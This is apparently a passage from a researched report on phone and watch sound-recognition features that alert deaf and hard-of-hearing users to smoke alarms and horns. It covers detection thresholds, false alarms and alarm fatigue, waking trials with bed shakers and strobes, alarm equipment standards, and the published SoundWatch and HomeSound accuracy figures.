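The true probability is about 0.04%, below even the 0.1% threshold. With these figures, a user who thinks a miss is 999 times worse than a false alarm should set the threshold on the uncorrected score at about 99.6%. That is much stricter than SoundWatch's 50% setting, even though she cares far more about misses than that setting implies.

The correction assumes that the mix of sounds has changed but the sounds themselves have not. It also treats every second as a separate decision with a life at stake. For smoke alarms, this overstates the harm of a missed second, because a device that misses the first second of an alarm will have many more chances to detect it.

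### Why repetition helps with smoke alarms but not horns

A smoke alarm repeats its pattern every four seconds for minutes. Suppose the device alerts the user only after detecting the alarm at the same point in three successive cycles. If each window has a 0.1% chance of a false detection and the errors are independent, the chance of three false detections in those cycles is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The device would then give a false alert about once every 32 years instead of 86 times a day.

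Requiring three detections in a row lowers recall only slightly. A device that detects 90% of cycles has a 73% chance of detecting the first three, but later cycles give it more chances. After ten cycles, or 40 seconds, the chance that it has detected three in a row is 99.5%. The main drawback is a delay of at least eight seconds from the first detection, which is usually acceptable for a smoke alarm.

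In practice, the errors are not independent. If the classifier mistakes one beep from a reversing lorry or an oven timer for a smoke alarm, it will probably mistake the next one too. Misses also tend to repeat, because a distant alarm that is too faint to recognise in its first cycle is likely to be too faint in its tenth. The real gains will therefore be smaller than these figures, though checking for the standard smoke-alarm rhythm of three pulses and a pause would rule out many household beeps.

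None of this helps with a single short horn blast. The device can split a 0.3-second blast into overlapping windows and classify each one, but the windows contain the same sound and the same noise, so the classifications will tend to be wrong together. If the device waits for a second blast, it will miss every driver who honks only once. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes a similar problem with collision warnings. An earlier warning gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary, and frequent unnecessary warnings reduce trust.

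A horn detector can run for fewer hours than a fire-alarm detector. If it runs only during an hour's walk beside traffic and makes one decision a second, it makes 3,600 decisions, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces between three and four false alerts. If the walker passes two real horns and the device detects both, about one alert in three is genuine. Some people would tolerate that ratio, which is far better than the one for fires because horns are common in traffic. The same threshold would produce far too many false alerts if the detector ran all night in a bedroom.

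### What users say they would accept

The eight deaf or hard-of-hearing people who tried SoundWatch would accept some mistakes to get fast alerts for urgent sounds, which broadly matches the cost rule. One told Jain and colleagues that a false alert would disturb him only for a moment, whereas a missed alarm would be a real problem. Another said that even a wrong alert would prompt her to look around for a honking car. For less urgent sounds, such as speech and laughter, seven of the eight preferred accuracy to speed because repeated errors would be annoying.

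Their answers also varied by place. At home, all eight wanted high accuracy and would wait longer for it, since they already knew most of what was happening there. In an office, six would accept moderate accuracy to get alerts sooner. Outdoors, four always wanted speed and four said it depended on the sound. The threshold has to depend on the sound as well as the place, because people want few interruptions at home, but a missed smoke alarm is most dangerous there.

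Six of the eight participants named 80% as the lowest accuracy they would generally accept. This is hard to turn into a threshold because 80% accuracy could mean missing one alarm in five or a quite different share. The participants had also used the watch for only about five minutes in each of three places. People who haven't been woken repeatedly by false fire alerts may underestimate how much they would mind them.

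On average, the watch users left 8.3 sounds switched on in a lounge but only 4.2 at a bus stop. Five guessed that background noise would make the app less accurate outdoors, so they switched off everything unimportant. One kept only horns, sirens and passing vehicles and thought it worked well. Switching off a sound is a crude way of setting its alert threshold too high to ever be reached. It spared these users false alarms about birds without making horns any harder to detect.

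Jain and colleagues suggest that a future app could let users choose the accuracy required for each sound. They also propose running two classifiers, a fast one for a few urgent sounds and a slower one for all other sounds and for doubtful cases. That would suit the preferences they recorded if the fast classifier were accurate enough, but the fastest one they tested was not.

### When false alarms cause misses

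False alarms can teach people to ignore real ones. The cost rule omits this effect because it treats a false alarm as a nuisance that ends when the user has checked. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding task while alarms went off, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest took an all-or-nothing approach.

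If users of sound alerts behaved like this, a lower threshold could make them less safe. Suppose that at a low threshold, a device detects 99% of real alarms, but only one alert in four is genuine. Users would respond to a quarter of the alerts, so they would act on about 25% of real alarms (0.99 × 0.25). At a higher threshold, the same device might detect only 90% of real alarms, but with three alerts in four genuine, users would act on about 68% of them (0.90 × 0.75). The device would miss ten times as many alarms at the higher threshold, but users would act on more than twice as many.

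This is probably too pessimistic about smoke alarms. The students were busy and in no danger, while someone whose watch reports smoke can check the kitchen in a minute. But the cost rule can allow for a weaker version of the effect. Let n be the immediate nuisance of a false alarm, and d the number of later real alarms that the user is expected to ignore because of it. Then

C_false = n + d × C_miss.

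With n at 1 and C_miss at 999, the threshold is 0.1%, as before, if false alarms have no lasting effect (d = 0). If each false alert instead has a 1% chance of making the user switch the feature off before the one real fire alarm she will ever need, d is 0.01, C_false is about 11, and the threshold rises to about 1.1%. Raising C_miss now raises C_false too, so however large C_miss is, the threshold can't fall below d / (1 + d), which here is just under 1%.

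Enough false alarms can matter as much as a miss. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on automated warnings, notes that designers usually set thresholds low to guard against misses and don't always realise that the resulting false alarms lead people to ignore the system. It cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods, in which a person with an automated aid did better than a person alone only when the aid gave relatively few false alarms.

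Most workplace evidence that people respond more slowly after many needless alarms comes from hospitals, where staff call the problem alarm fatigue. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They timed the nurses' responses to potentially critical alarms and counted how many alarms that needed no action the patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On an ordinary ward, the corresponding times were 7.7 and 15.6 minutes.

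The study does not show that the alarms caused the delay. Patients whose monitors go off constantly may also keep their nurses busier, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload. Some evidence also suggests that experienced staff ignore alarms selectively. In a later study at the same hospital, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. HealthDay reported that the delays endangered none of the 100 patients, and quoted Bonafide as saying the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter.

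Nurses can do this because they know the patient and can tell the alarms apart. A deaf person asleep in the room next to a fire has only the vibration on her wrist. If it feels the same for a smoke alarm as for a barking dog, she has to wake up and read the screen to know which it is. Participants in the SoundWatch study asked for different vibrations for urgent and ordinary sounds, which would let a user ignore the dog and still respond to the fire without any change to the classifier.

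Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015), in *Alarm system management*, conclude from a review of hospital research that the share of alarms carrying useful information predicts people's responses better than the total number of alarms does. By that standard, even a correct alert can be a problem if it isn't useful. In the intensive care rooms that Bonafide and colleagues studied, about 76% of the alarms for clinical conditions described the patient's state correctly, but only 13% called for any action. Similarly, a horn detector on a busy street could recognise every horn, but most of the horns would be meant for somebody else. Those alerts would count as successes in a test, but the user would gradually stop looking at her watch.

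Hospitals produce far more alarms than a phone or watch is likely to. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* gives a figure of about 820 a day for each adult patient in intensive care. But people can lose interest even without hundreds of alerts a day. Some of the ten participants in Huang and colleagues' three-week trial stopped paying attention to SoundWatch before the trial ended.

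### False alarms that other people pay for

Apple's crash detection shows how false alarms can burden people other than the user. The feature, introduced in 2022, uses a phone or watch to detect a serious car crash and calls the emergency services if the owner does not cancel in time. Skiers and roller-coaster riders soon set it off by accident. Gizmodo's *If Your iPhone Calls for Help, Don't Hang Up* cites 185 false crash notifications in one week in Summit County, Colorado, which has several ski resorts. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 463*, a sheriff's office in Bonner County blamed skiers' watches for a sharp rise in accidental calls, which made up nearly 30% of its emergency calls one Saturday.

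A false call briefly embarrasses the skier, but it also ties up a dispatcher and a phone line for several minutes, and someone having a heart attack may have to wait. A threshold that looks sensible when C_false includes only the owner's trouble may be much too low once C_false includes everyone's. Apple changed the software and sent staff to Summit County. It also passed some of the work to owners by telling them to stay on the line and explain that they were safe.

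Sound Recognition alerts only the user, so its false alarms don't burden dispatchers, which is a reason to set its threshold somewhat lower than the one for automatic emergency calls. But its false alarms are also unlikely to draw public complaints. Apple had to respond when automatic calls from skiers' devices were filling a county's emergency line, whereas a deaf person whose phone wakes them for no reason will probably just switch the feature off.

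### Maker or user?

The maker can measure the trade-off between misses and false alerts better than users can, since it can play thousands of recordings to the device and count the errors. But it doesn't know how much each kind of error matters to a particular person. Someone who lives alone and has no other alarm may accept a false alert every week, while a neighbour with a certified strobe and a hearing partner may reasonably want no more than one a year. This is a reason to let users choose the threshold.

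Deaf users who adjust the threshold by experience, though, will tend to set it too high. They notice most false alarms, because the device wakes them and there is no fire, but they rarely notice misses, because the device stays silent and they can't hear the alarm. If they correct only the errors they notice, they will keep raising the threshold without knowing when it is too high. Muting a sound, which SoundWatch allows for anything from a minute to forever, carries a similar risk. Nurses interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who, with her back to a patient, missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

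A single slider for all sounds would also work poorly. The app in Huang and colleagues' trial had one adjustable loudness limit, and a participant complained that raising it to stop one kind of alert affected all the others. He wanted a separate trigger level for each sound. Huang and colleagues add that the device could adjust some levels itself, for instance by requiring more certainty before reporting a smoke alarm in a hospital, where medical equipment beeps all day. That would prevent many false alarms, but the device could also miss a real smoke alarm, and a patient who can't hear it might not know that her watch had become less sensitive.

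Alerts could also show uncertainty. Seven of the ten participants liked a design that put "Maybe" before an uncertain label and listed alternatives, although one objected that it could give him three wrong answers instead of one. For a smoke alarm, an uncertain detection could trigger a short vibration and a high-confidence one a long, strong vibration. This would still wake some people unnecessarily, but they would have a reason to treat the strong signal differently.

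The most useful design would probably let users choose a setting for each sound from options that state their error rates, such as "about one false alert a month, misses 1 alarm in 20" or "about one a year, misses 1 in 5". Users could then weigh the errors without knowing what a threshold is. The maker could set a sensible default for smoke alarms and require a second confirmation before anyone turned those alerts off. But the maker would have to measure both figures in homes like the user's, and no setting on Apple's or Google's phones currently shows either.

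## From alert to response: waking trials and certified alarm equipment

Even when a classifier recognises an alarm, its user may never notice the alert. Her chance of noticing an alarm is a product of five probabilities, where "running" means that the device is with her and switched on:

P(she notices) = P(running) × P(captured, if running) × P(recognised, if captured) × P(delivered, if recognised) × P(noticed, if delivered).

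With illustrative values, which come from no measurement,

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68.

The classifier misses 10% of the alarms it receives, but the person misses 32% of all alarms. A perfect classifier would only raise the share of alarms the person catches from 68% to 75%.

Each probability has to describe the situation in which the alarm sounds, because a whole-day average can be badly wrong at night. Many people charge their watches while they sleep. If the user wears hers on only 40% of nights, the first factor falls from 0.90 to 0.40, and her chance of noticing a night-time alarm falls to about 30%. Nearly half of US fire deaths occur between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to *Waking Effectiveness of Audible, Visual and Vibratory Emergency Alarms* (Du Bois, Ashley and colleagues, 2005).

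A fire can also silence a smoke alarm before a device has alerted its user. Du Bois and colleagues report that a smoke alarm's horn weakens once the air around it reaches 92 °C and falls silent at 114 °C, which can happen within a minute if the alarm is next to the burning room. A device that waits for several cycles of the alarm before alerting its user may then have fewer cycles to detect than its designers assumed. Linked alarms help too, because the ones further from the fire keep sounding.

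### Who wakes, and to what

Researchers have tested the last step, noticing the alert, on sleepers with conventional equipment. Du Bois and colleagues at Combustion Science & Engineering, a fire-engineering firm, presented their trial at Gallaudet University in Washington in November 2005. They recruited 34 people with normal hearing, 45 who were hard of hearing and 32 who were profoundly deaf. They monitored each person's sleep stage in a laboratory and switched on one device for two minutes during light, deep or dreaming sleep. If the person did not wake, they waited two minutes and tried another device. They stopped testing each person after three awakenings.

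The table shows the percentage of presentations that woke someone.

| Signal | Hearing | Hard of hearing | Deaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alarm, 3,100 Hz | 92% | 57% | 0% |
| Low-frequency alarm, 450 Hz | 100% | 92% | 11% |
| Strobe light, 110 candela | 32% | 34% | 57% |
| Bed shaker, continuous | 92% | 82% | 93% |
| Bed shaker, intermittent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low-frequency alarm greatly helped hard-of-hearing sleepers but did little for deaf ones. *General Results*, a set of Gallaudet University conference slides, attributes the deaf group's 11% to two participants who had some hearing at low pitches. The strobe worked poorly in all three groups, although US fire codes recommended it for deaf people. A continuous bed shaker woke deaf sleepers about as often as a standard alarm woke hearing ones.

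Du Bois and colleagues also combined the groups into one score per device, weighted by their shares of the US adult population: 83% hearing, 14% hard of hearing and 3% deaf. The standard alarm scored 83%, even though it never woke a deaf participant. Because deaf people count for only 3% of the score, it isn't a useful guide to choosing equipment for them, and a classifier's overall accuracy isn't either, for the same reason. The 90% score reported for the low-frequency alarm looks wrong, since the stated weights produce 96%.

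The intermittent shaker's 100% result needs some caution, because the paper doesn't say how many presentations it is based on and the firm had a commercial interest. A grant record from the NIH, the US government's medical research funder, describes the project's goal as a portable device that would recognise the sound of a smoke alarm and wake a deaf person. Hearing Review's *SafeAwake Awakens Deaf and Hard of Hearing Individuals to a Smoke Alarm* describes such a product, from a company in the same Maryland town as the firm, and repeats the company's statement that an NIH-funded study found it 100% effective.

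### Waking people from deep sleep

An Australian trial found lower figures for shakers. Bruck and Thomas (2007), in *Waking effectiveness of alarms (auditory, visual and tactile) for adults*, tested 38 adults aged 18 to 77 with mild to moderately severe hearing loss, none of whom was deaf. Most slept in their own bedrooms while a technician elsewhere in the house monitored their brain activity. Once the sleeper was in deep sleep, the technician ran a signal at its lowest strength for 30 seconds, paused, and repeated it at greater strengths until the sleeper pressed a bedside button. Anyone still asleep after the strongest level got another three minutes of it. The signals pulsed in the smoke-alarm rhythm, except for the strobe, which used a similar one.

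Bruck and Thomas chose a benchmark strength for each signal. For sounds, it was 75 dBA at the pillow, the minimum in the US fire code. For shakers, it was their strength as sold. The strobe's lowest level already exceeded the code's requirement, so the table counts people who woke at that level.

| Signal | Woke at or below the benchmark | Slept through every level |
|---|---|---|
| 520 Hz square wave | 33 of 36 (92%) | 0 |
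| 400 Hz square wave | 32 of 37 (86%) | 2 |
| 3,100 Hz pure tone | 18 of 32 (56%) | 5 |
| Pillow shaker | 25 of 30 (83%) | 1 |
| Bed shaker | 28 of 35 (80%) | 4 |
| Strobe light | 10 of 37 (27%) | 16 |

The two trials are easy to mix up because in both, a low-pitched alarm woke 92% of hard-of-hearing people. The 2005 trial used a 450 Hz alarm that sounded for two minutes, while the 2007 trial used a 520 Hz square wave, which also contains higher pitches, and played it for up to 30 seconds at each level. Bruck and Thomas describe the 2005 sounds as "less than 75 dB", whereas Du Bois and colleagues give their level as more than 75 dB.

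Press reports omitted other details. AudiologyOnline reported that up to 43% of the people in the 2007 trial slept through the standard high-pitched signal. At 75 dBA, 14 of 32 people (44%) did. Nine of the 14 woke when the technician made the tone louder, and the other five slept through 95 dBA. A louder alarm would therefore have helped most of the 14, though few bedrooms get 95 dBA from an alarm in the hall.

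The difference between 100% and 80% for pulsing bed shakers is harder to explain. The 2005 trial gave sleepers two minutes to wake and the 2007 trial gave them 30 seconds at each level, but people who woke generally did so quickly in both. The shakers also differed, and nobody can compare their strength because the 2005 paper gives it in a unit that the product standards don't use. Bruck and Thomas also cite a small 1995 study by Murphy and colleagues in which a shop-bought bed shaker woke 70% of hard-of-hearing sleepers from deep sleep. On this evidence, 70% to 80% is a safer assumption for deep sleep than 100%. Using 80% instead of 90% in the last step of the example chain lowers the person's chance of noticing the alarm from 68% to 60%.

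In the 2007 trial, the bed shaker worked less well for people aged 60 or over. The result was only just statistically significant, and Bruck and Thomas had compared the age groups on six signals, so chance could account for it. But Du Bois and colleagues also found that people over 60 woke to fewer presentations of every device except the intermittent shaker. Alcohol has a stronger effect than age. Thomas and Bruck's *Strobe Lights, Pillow Shakers and Bed Shakers as Smoke Alarm Signals* reports a parallel trial on hearing adults aged 18 to 26 who had drunk enough to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. At the strength sold in shops, the pillow shaker woke 11 of 19 and the bed shaker woke 18 of 28. Deaf people who have been drinking may be no easier to wake.

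Even the sober participants probably woke more readily than they would on an ordinary night, because they had electrodes on their heads and knew that researchers would try to wake them. *Alarm Technologies to Wake Sleeping People* (Smedberg, Ronchi and Hutchison, 2022) cites earlier research in which making a signal meaningful to sleepers beforehand raised the share who woke from 25% to 90%. Smedberg and colleagues therefore recommend using waking rates from such trials only to rank devices within a study. Bruck and Thomas likewise expect their own results to overestimate waking in ordinary homes.

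### What this means for a phone or watch

Few waking trials have tested phones or watches. Smedberg and colleagues found twelve studies with data on waking, covering thirteen technologies, and describe the research on vibrating wristbands, pagers and phones under pillows as limited. They also warn that a phone under a pillow could be a fire hazard. They do not cover a phone's camera flash, which Google offers as one form of alert. A 110-candela strobe woke deaf sleepers in only 57% of presentations, so there is little reason to trust a phone's flash to wake them.

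The 2007 trial suggests that the strength of a device's vibration is a poor guide to whether it will wake people. At the benchmark level, the pillow shaker's measured vibration was only about a seventh as strong as the bed shaker's (0.258 against 1.91 metres per second squared), yet it woke about the same share of people. The pillow shaker lay directly under the sleeper's head and also made a faint noise, whereas the bed shaker's vibration had to pass through a mattress. A watch's motor is also much weaker than a bed shaker's. The watch touches the skin, which may make up for some of the difference, but only a trial with sleeping deaf people could show how much.

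Users also cannot tell from a daytime test whether an alert will wake them. Bruck and Thomas measured how loud each sound had to be for participants to hear it while awake. For the standard tone, the typical level needed to wake them was 17.5 dB higher, and how well they heard it while awake explained only about a quarter of the variation in who woke. A user who clearly feels her watch buzz in the afternoon has therefore learned little about whether it would wake her at night.

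The timing results are more directly useful to app makers. In the 2005 trial, 88% of awakenings came within 30 seconds of the device starting, and in the 2007 trial most came within ten seconds of the start of the level that woke the person. Bruck and Thomas conclude that an alarm should probably sound for 10 to 15 seconds, stop, and start again, because people mostly wake soon after a signal starts. An app that buzzes only once for a smoke alarm gives a sleeper just one such start.

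A strobe or flashing screen may work well for people who are awake. Bruck and Thomas concluded that strobes should no longer be recommended as the only means of waking hearing and hard-of-hearing people, but they explicitly excluded deaf people and anyone awake from that conclusion. The Vision 20/20 Project, a fire-safety programme, recommends a low-frequency sound with a bed shaker for hard-of-hearing people and a bed shaker with a visual alert for deaf people in its *Smoke Alarms for People with Hearing Loss*.

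### What the equipment standards test

Makers of conventional alarms can pay an independent laboratory to check their products against a published standard. The American standards come from UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories), a safety organisation that also tests products, and from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). Standards marked "BS" are British, and those marked "EN" are European. Except for UL 217, the requirements below come from Smedberg and colleagues' 2022 review, and later editions of the American standards may differ.

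| Document | Subject | Main requirements | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 217, 10th edition (2024) | Smoke alarms | Detect smouldering and flaming foam, ignore cooking smoke, sound at 85 dBA at 10 feet for four minutes, withstand damp and power surges | Whether the occupant wakes |
| UL 1971, 3rd edition | Strobes, shakers and fans for people with hearing loss | One or two flashes a second; shaker movement of at least 3.2 mm, 60 to 120 times a second | How to measure the shaker's movement |
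| NFPA 72 | Installing alarm systems | 75 dBA or more at the pillow and a 520 Hz tone for sleepers; strobes within 4.9 metres of the pillow | How strong a shaker must be |
| BS 5446-3 (2015) | Home alarm systems for DHH people | Vibrating pads that pulse and exceed a set acceleration; low-pitched sounders of at least 75 dBA at 1 metre | Whether the pad wakes a given sleeper |
| EN 54-23 (2010) | Fixed visual alarms | White or red flashes, 0.5 to 2 a second, with a minimum spread of light | Whether the light wakes anyone |

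UL 217 is the newest of these. The *Standards Update Notice* from Intertek, a testing company, lists a revision dated 14 January 2026 that takes effect in January 2029. Intertek will withdraw its reports on products that it has not confirmed against the revised standard by then. The British Standards Institution still lists *BS 5446-3:2015 Detection and alarm devices for dwellings* as current.

The ninth edition of the smoke alarm standard UL 217 introduced a test that would suit sound-recognition apps. In *UL 217, Standard for Smoke Alarms Published with New Technical Requirements*, Heizman, of the alarm maker Kidde, and Michael, of UL's testing company, explain that the laboratory exposes an alarm to cooking smoke, which it must ignore, and immediately afterwards to a flaming foam fire, which it must detect. Running the tests back to back makes it hard for a maker to avoid false alarms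 by building an alarm too insensitive to detect real fires. An equivalent app test would play an oven timer and then a smoke alarm without changing the app's detection threshold.

Standards for conventional equipment also cover the first step of the chain, whether the device is working. The contents list of BSI's *BS EN 14604:2005* (2005), the European standard for home smoke alarms, includes tests of the battery fault warning, varying supply voltage, sounder durability, heat, cold, damp, corrosion and impact. UL 268, which covers detectors in larger systems, goes further. According to Intertek, it requires a trouble signal for every sensor failure that the maker predicts. Such warnings help only if somebody can perceive them, and many smoke alarms signal a weak battery with a chirp that a deaf owner may never hear.

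None of the five documents requires a trial with sleeping people, though research on waking influenced the American code's 520 Hz tone. The laboratory measures sound, light or movement, and the committee that wrote the standard judges how much will be enough. For shakers, Smedberg and colleagues consider even the measurement unsatisfactory. They call for a new standard that would work for any vibrating device wherever people put it, so that the same test could be used for a watch and a pad under the mattress. They want laboratory trials with sleeping DHH people to set the strength.

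The Fire Industry Association (FIA), a British trade body, said in its *Smoke Alarms Devices statement* (2020) that no product had independent certification to BS 5446-3, the British standard for smoke alarms for deaf people. It said that makers designed their systems to comply, but that high testing costs and relatively low demand made certification "unjustifiable". The FIA's working group proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which the smoke alarm itself must have approval and its maker should approve the strobes and vibrating pads that work with it. A British buyer may therefore own a certified smoke alarm linked to a vibrating pad that no independent laboratory has tested against BS 5446-3.

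### Devices that listen for another alarm

SafeAwake, a bedside unit that listens for a smoke alarm, responds by shaking the bed, flashing a light and sounding a low-pitched tone. An outside laboratory confirmed that it met UL's testing requirements as a "secondary notification device", according to Hearing Review's *SafeAwake Smoke Alarm Meets UL Requirements*. A similar unit, the Lifetone HL, is UL-listed, according to *Lifetone HL Bedside Fire Alarm and Clock*, a page from the seller MaxiAids.

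Both products have a much easier recognition task than a phone app because they listen only for the standard smoke-alarm rhythm, from one spot beside the bed. Lifetone's manual requires the home to already have alarms that comply with UL 217. If those alarms also play voice messages, the words must fit into the 1.5-second pause or come after eight full cycles. The manual rules out use in boats, recreational vehicles, mobile homes and hospitals. SafeAwake will not respond to an alarm that sounds continuously, according to Diglo's *SafeAwake Fire Alarm Aid with Bed Shaker*. These limits are inconvenient, but a buyer can use them to see which alarms the device will miss.

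The power supply is also better than a phone's. According to MaxiAids, the Lifetone's battery backup lasts at least seven days, and its display shows when the power is cut, the batteries are low or the shaker is unplugged. A phone also shows when its battery is low, but its owner may be asleep when the battery runs out.

It is less clear whether a UL listing covers recognition. Smedberg and colleagues note that bed and pillow shakers often connect to the fire alarm by recognising its sound, yet none of their summaries of 19 codes and standards includes a test of how often a device recognises an alarm. BS 5446-3 comes closest because it covers the links between components, but BSI gives wiring and radio as its examples and does not mention sound. The Fire Protection Research Foundation, which commissioned the 2022 review, wrote that portable devices that vibrate when they detect an alarm's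 sound are not standardised and that their effectiveness is "not fully understood". A laboratory can therefore certify such a unit's electrical safety, tone and shaker, but no standard in the review sets a maximum rate at which it may miss alarms.

Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Firefighter Smoke Listener* (2016) lists a device that sits near a smoke alarm, recognises the rhythm of its sound and alerts a home-security panel. The certificate is for Zigbee, a standard for wireless communication between household devices. It is evidence that the listener can communicate with the panel, but it does not show how well the listener recognises alarms.

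Phone and watch features fall outside UL 217, the main US smoke-alarm standard, which defines a smoke alarm as a self-contained device with its own smoke sensor. A phone might count as a vibrating signal under UL 1971, but testing under that standard would cover only the phone's vibration, and the size requirements suit a bed shaker better than a watch. In Britain, the FIA's *Guidance on installation of vibrating tactile devices* treats vibrating pads as equipment for sleepers and portable vibrating pagers as equipment for people who are awake, so a watch belongs with the pagers.

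Whether a product is legally a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The European Union's definition includes software intended to compensate for a disability, which could describe an app that tells deaf people about sirens. The US definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or to affect the body's functions, which fits such an app less well. Apple's advice not to rely on Sound Recognition where someone could be harmed supports treating it as a general convenience, but Apple's promotion of siren alerts to deaf users supports treating it as a medical device. The legal status of these features is therefore arguable, at least in Europe. Apple has gone through medical approval for a related product, its software for using earphones as hearing aids, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2024.

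### Should apps need a certificate?

One reason to certify alarm equipment is that users cannot check it themselves. Crawford (2019) of the Vision 20/20 Project warned in a letter that smoke alarms sold online without independent testing might fail to detect a fire, sound an alarm or operate in time. Deaf users cannot check a sound-recognition app themselves either, but a laboratory could play it hundreds of alarms and publish its miss rate.

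The FIA's statement is the best evidence against making certification compulsory. If makers of dedicated equipment found testing too expensive for a small market, a phone company might respond to the same requirement by removing smoke alarm recognition from a free feature. Its users would lose an alert that works in places where they have no other equipment. Of the 27 people in Smedberg and colleagues' survey who said what they did in hotels, 19 relied entirely on the hotel to provide a suitable alarm. For them, a phone that can detect the corridor alarm is a useful backup if the hotel forgets to provide one.

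Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 deaf people would own a linked bed-shaker system that alerts them to 90% of night-time fires, and the other 80 would have nothing. If all 100 had a fire at home at night, 18 would get an alert. If everyone also had a phone or watch feature with the 30% night-time figure from earlier, 30 would get an alert, even if all 20 owners unplugged their shakers and relied on the feature. In that case, more people would get an alert without the feature only if more than a third of them would then have the linked system. But each owner who unplugged her shaker would cut her own chance of an alert from 90% to 30%, while keeping both would raise it to about 93% if their failures were independent.

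This favours keeping the feature but making it harder to mistake for a fire alarm. A maker that wanted to advertise its app as night-time protection could apply for a certificate covering only three-pulse smoke alarms and a device charging beside the bed, connected to a shaker. The laboratory would publish the miss rate and check that the shaker starts. It could replay the same recordings automatically after each software update, which would cost much less than repeating a fire test. Alerts for horns and dogs would need no certificate.

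People are more likely to depend on a free app if the alternative is expensive, and Diglo charges $399.95 for SafeAwake. *Saving Lives Beyond Sound* (Behanna, 2026) reported in September that some fire departments in Ohio install similar units for smoke and carbon monoxide alarms free of charge. Someone with such a unit can use her phone as a second alert.

App makers could adopt one part of the equipment standards without waiting for a certificate. A phone can check whether its sound recognition is on, whether it is charging and whether its microphone is picking up sound. It could show a message at bedtime if any of these checks fails, and a watch could warn its owner when she puts it on the charger that it cannot wake her from there.

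## What the laboratory accuracy figures measure

Sound-recognition apps are not certified, so the main evidence on how well they recognise alarms comes from researchers who made or played sounds near a device and counted the correct labels. Much of this evidence uses recordings made for two University of Washington systems, HomeSound and SoundWatch. Their overall accuracies, 85.9% for HomeSound and 81.2% for SoundWatch, are averages over long lists of sounds, in which a smoke alarm has no more weight than rattling cutlery or a chirping bird.

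### HomeSound: five homes and 1,200 recordings

*HomeSound* (Jain, Mack and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of tablets that listen in several rooms of a deaf person's home and send alerts to a smartwatch. The researchers trained the classifier on clips from online sound libraries but tested it on new recordings, a harder and fairer test than using clips held back from the same libraries. In each of five homes, they recorded sounds in the bedroom, kitchen and living room through a tablet's own microphone, taking five ten-second samples at each of three distances. This gave 1,200 recordings of 16 sounds, an average of 75 per sound.

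Accuracy varied widely between sounds around the 85.9% average. The classifier recognised every recording of cutlery but only 45.3% of dishwasher recordings and 50.7% of alarm clock recordings. It labelled another 38.4% of the alarm clock recordings as a ringing phone. Jain and colleagues single out the three best and three worst sounds, and hazard alarms are in neither group. The worst three scored 60% or less, so recall for hazard alarms could have been anywhere from 60% upwards.

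Each room had its own classifier, which made the task easier. The bedroom classifier chose from only seven sounds, plus "unknown", and never had to tell an alarm from a microwave. The researchers did add sounds from other rooms, which the classifier was supposed to reject.

Accuracy was almost the same at 5 feet (85.5%) and 15 feet (87.1%), although a sound in the open is about 9.5 dB weaker at 15 feet. Accuracy must eventually fall as a sound gets fainter, so the similar results suggest that most recordings were easily loud enough to recognize even at 15 feet. The test did not include anything like a basement alarm that reaches a closed bedroom at 30 dBA, which is much harder to recognize.

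The researchers played extracts from videos on a laptop or phone with external speakers instead of setting off real fire alarms. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the score. A real alarm in the same room would probably be louder and so easier to detect, unless it overloaded the microphone. But a real alarm down the hall would be muffled and mixed with echoes, which a speaker a few feet away does not reproduce.

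### SoundWatch and the 97.6%

The SoundWatch test followed the same plan with a smartwatch. Jain and colleagues recorded 540 clips, 27 for each of 20 sounds, in three homes, three offices and three outdoor places, again at 5, 10 and 15 feet. They again used a laptop or phone to play sounds that were hard to produce, including fire alarms, all taken from 54 videos. The most accurate of their four networks, VGG-lite, labelled 81.2% of all clips correctly, but only 71.2% of the outdoor clips.

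The paper's summary also gives an accuracy of 97.6% for the "three highest-priority sounds", which are fire or smoke alarms, alarm clocks and door knocks. This figure does not cover sirens or car horns, which belong to a medium-priority group of ten sounds, even though DHH people rank sirens highly.

The 97.6% figure is also high because the list has only three sounds. Jain and colleagues trained a separate version of the network for each list, and a network trained on only those three sounds cannot label an alarm clock as a phone. The ten-sound version could make that error, and it recognised only 77.8% of alarm clocks. Someone who wants alerts for sirens as well as fire alarms needs a longer list, so they cannot count on 97.6% accuracy.

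### What the watch reported when it was wrong

For the ten-sound version, Jain and colleagues published a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each sound played and a column for each label the network gave. It is more useful than any of the averages because it separates alerts with the wrong label from missing alerts. The matrix gives shares rounded to one decimal place. The table below converts them to approximate counts, assuming 27 clips of each sound and treating a printed "0" as no clips and "0.0" as one. These assumptions fit the exact percentages given elsewhere in the paper, such as 88.9% for sirens, which is 24 out of 27.

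| Sound played | Right label | Wrong label | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard alarm | 23 or 24 | 2 or 3 as siren, 1 as alarm clock | 0 |
| Siren | 24 | 1 as hazard alarm, 1 as car horn | 1 |
| Car horn | 26 | 1 as siren | 0 |

By the usual definition, the network missed seven or eight of these 81 clips, a miss rate of 9% to 10%. But only one clip, a siren, produced no alert. If any vibration is enough to make the user look around, the more relevant miss rate is about 1%. That is encouraging, but 27 clips per sound are far too few to establish such a low rate. The real watch could fail to alert the user more often, because of its cutoffs for score and loudness.

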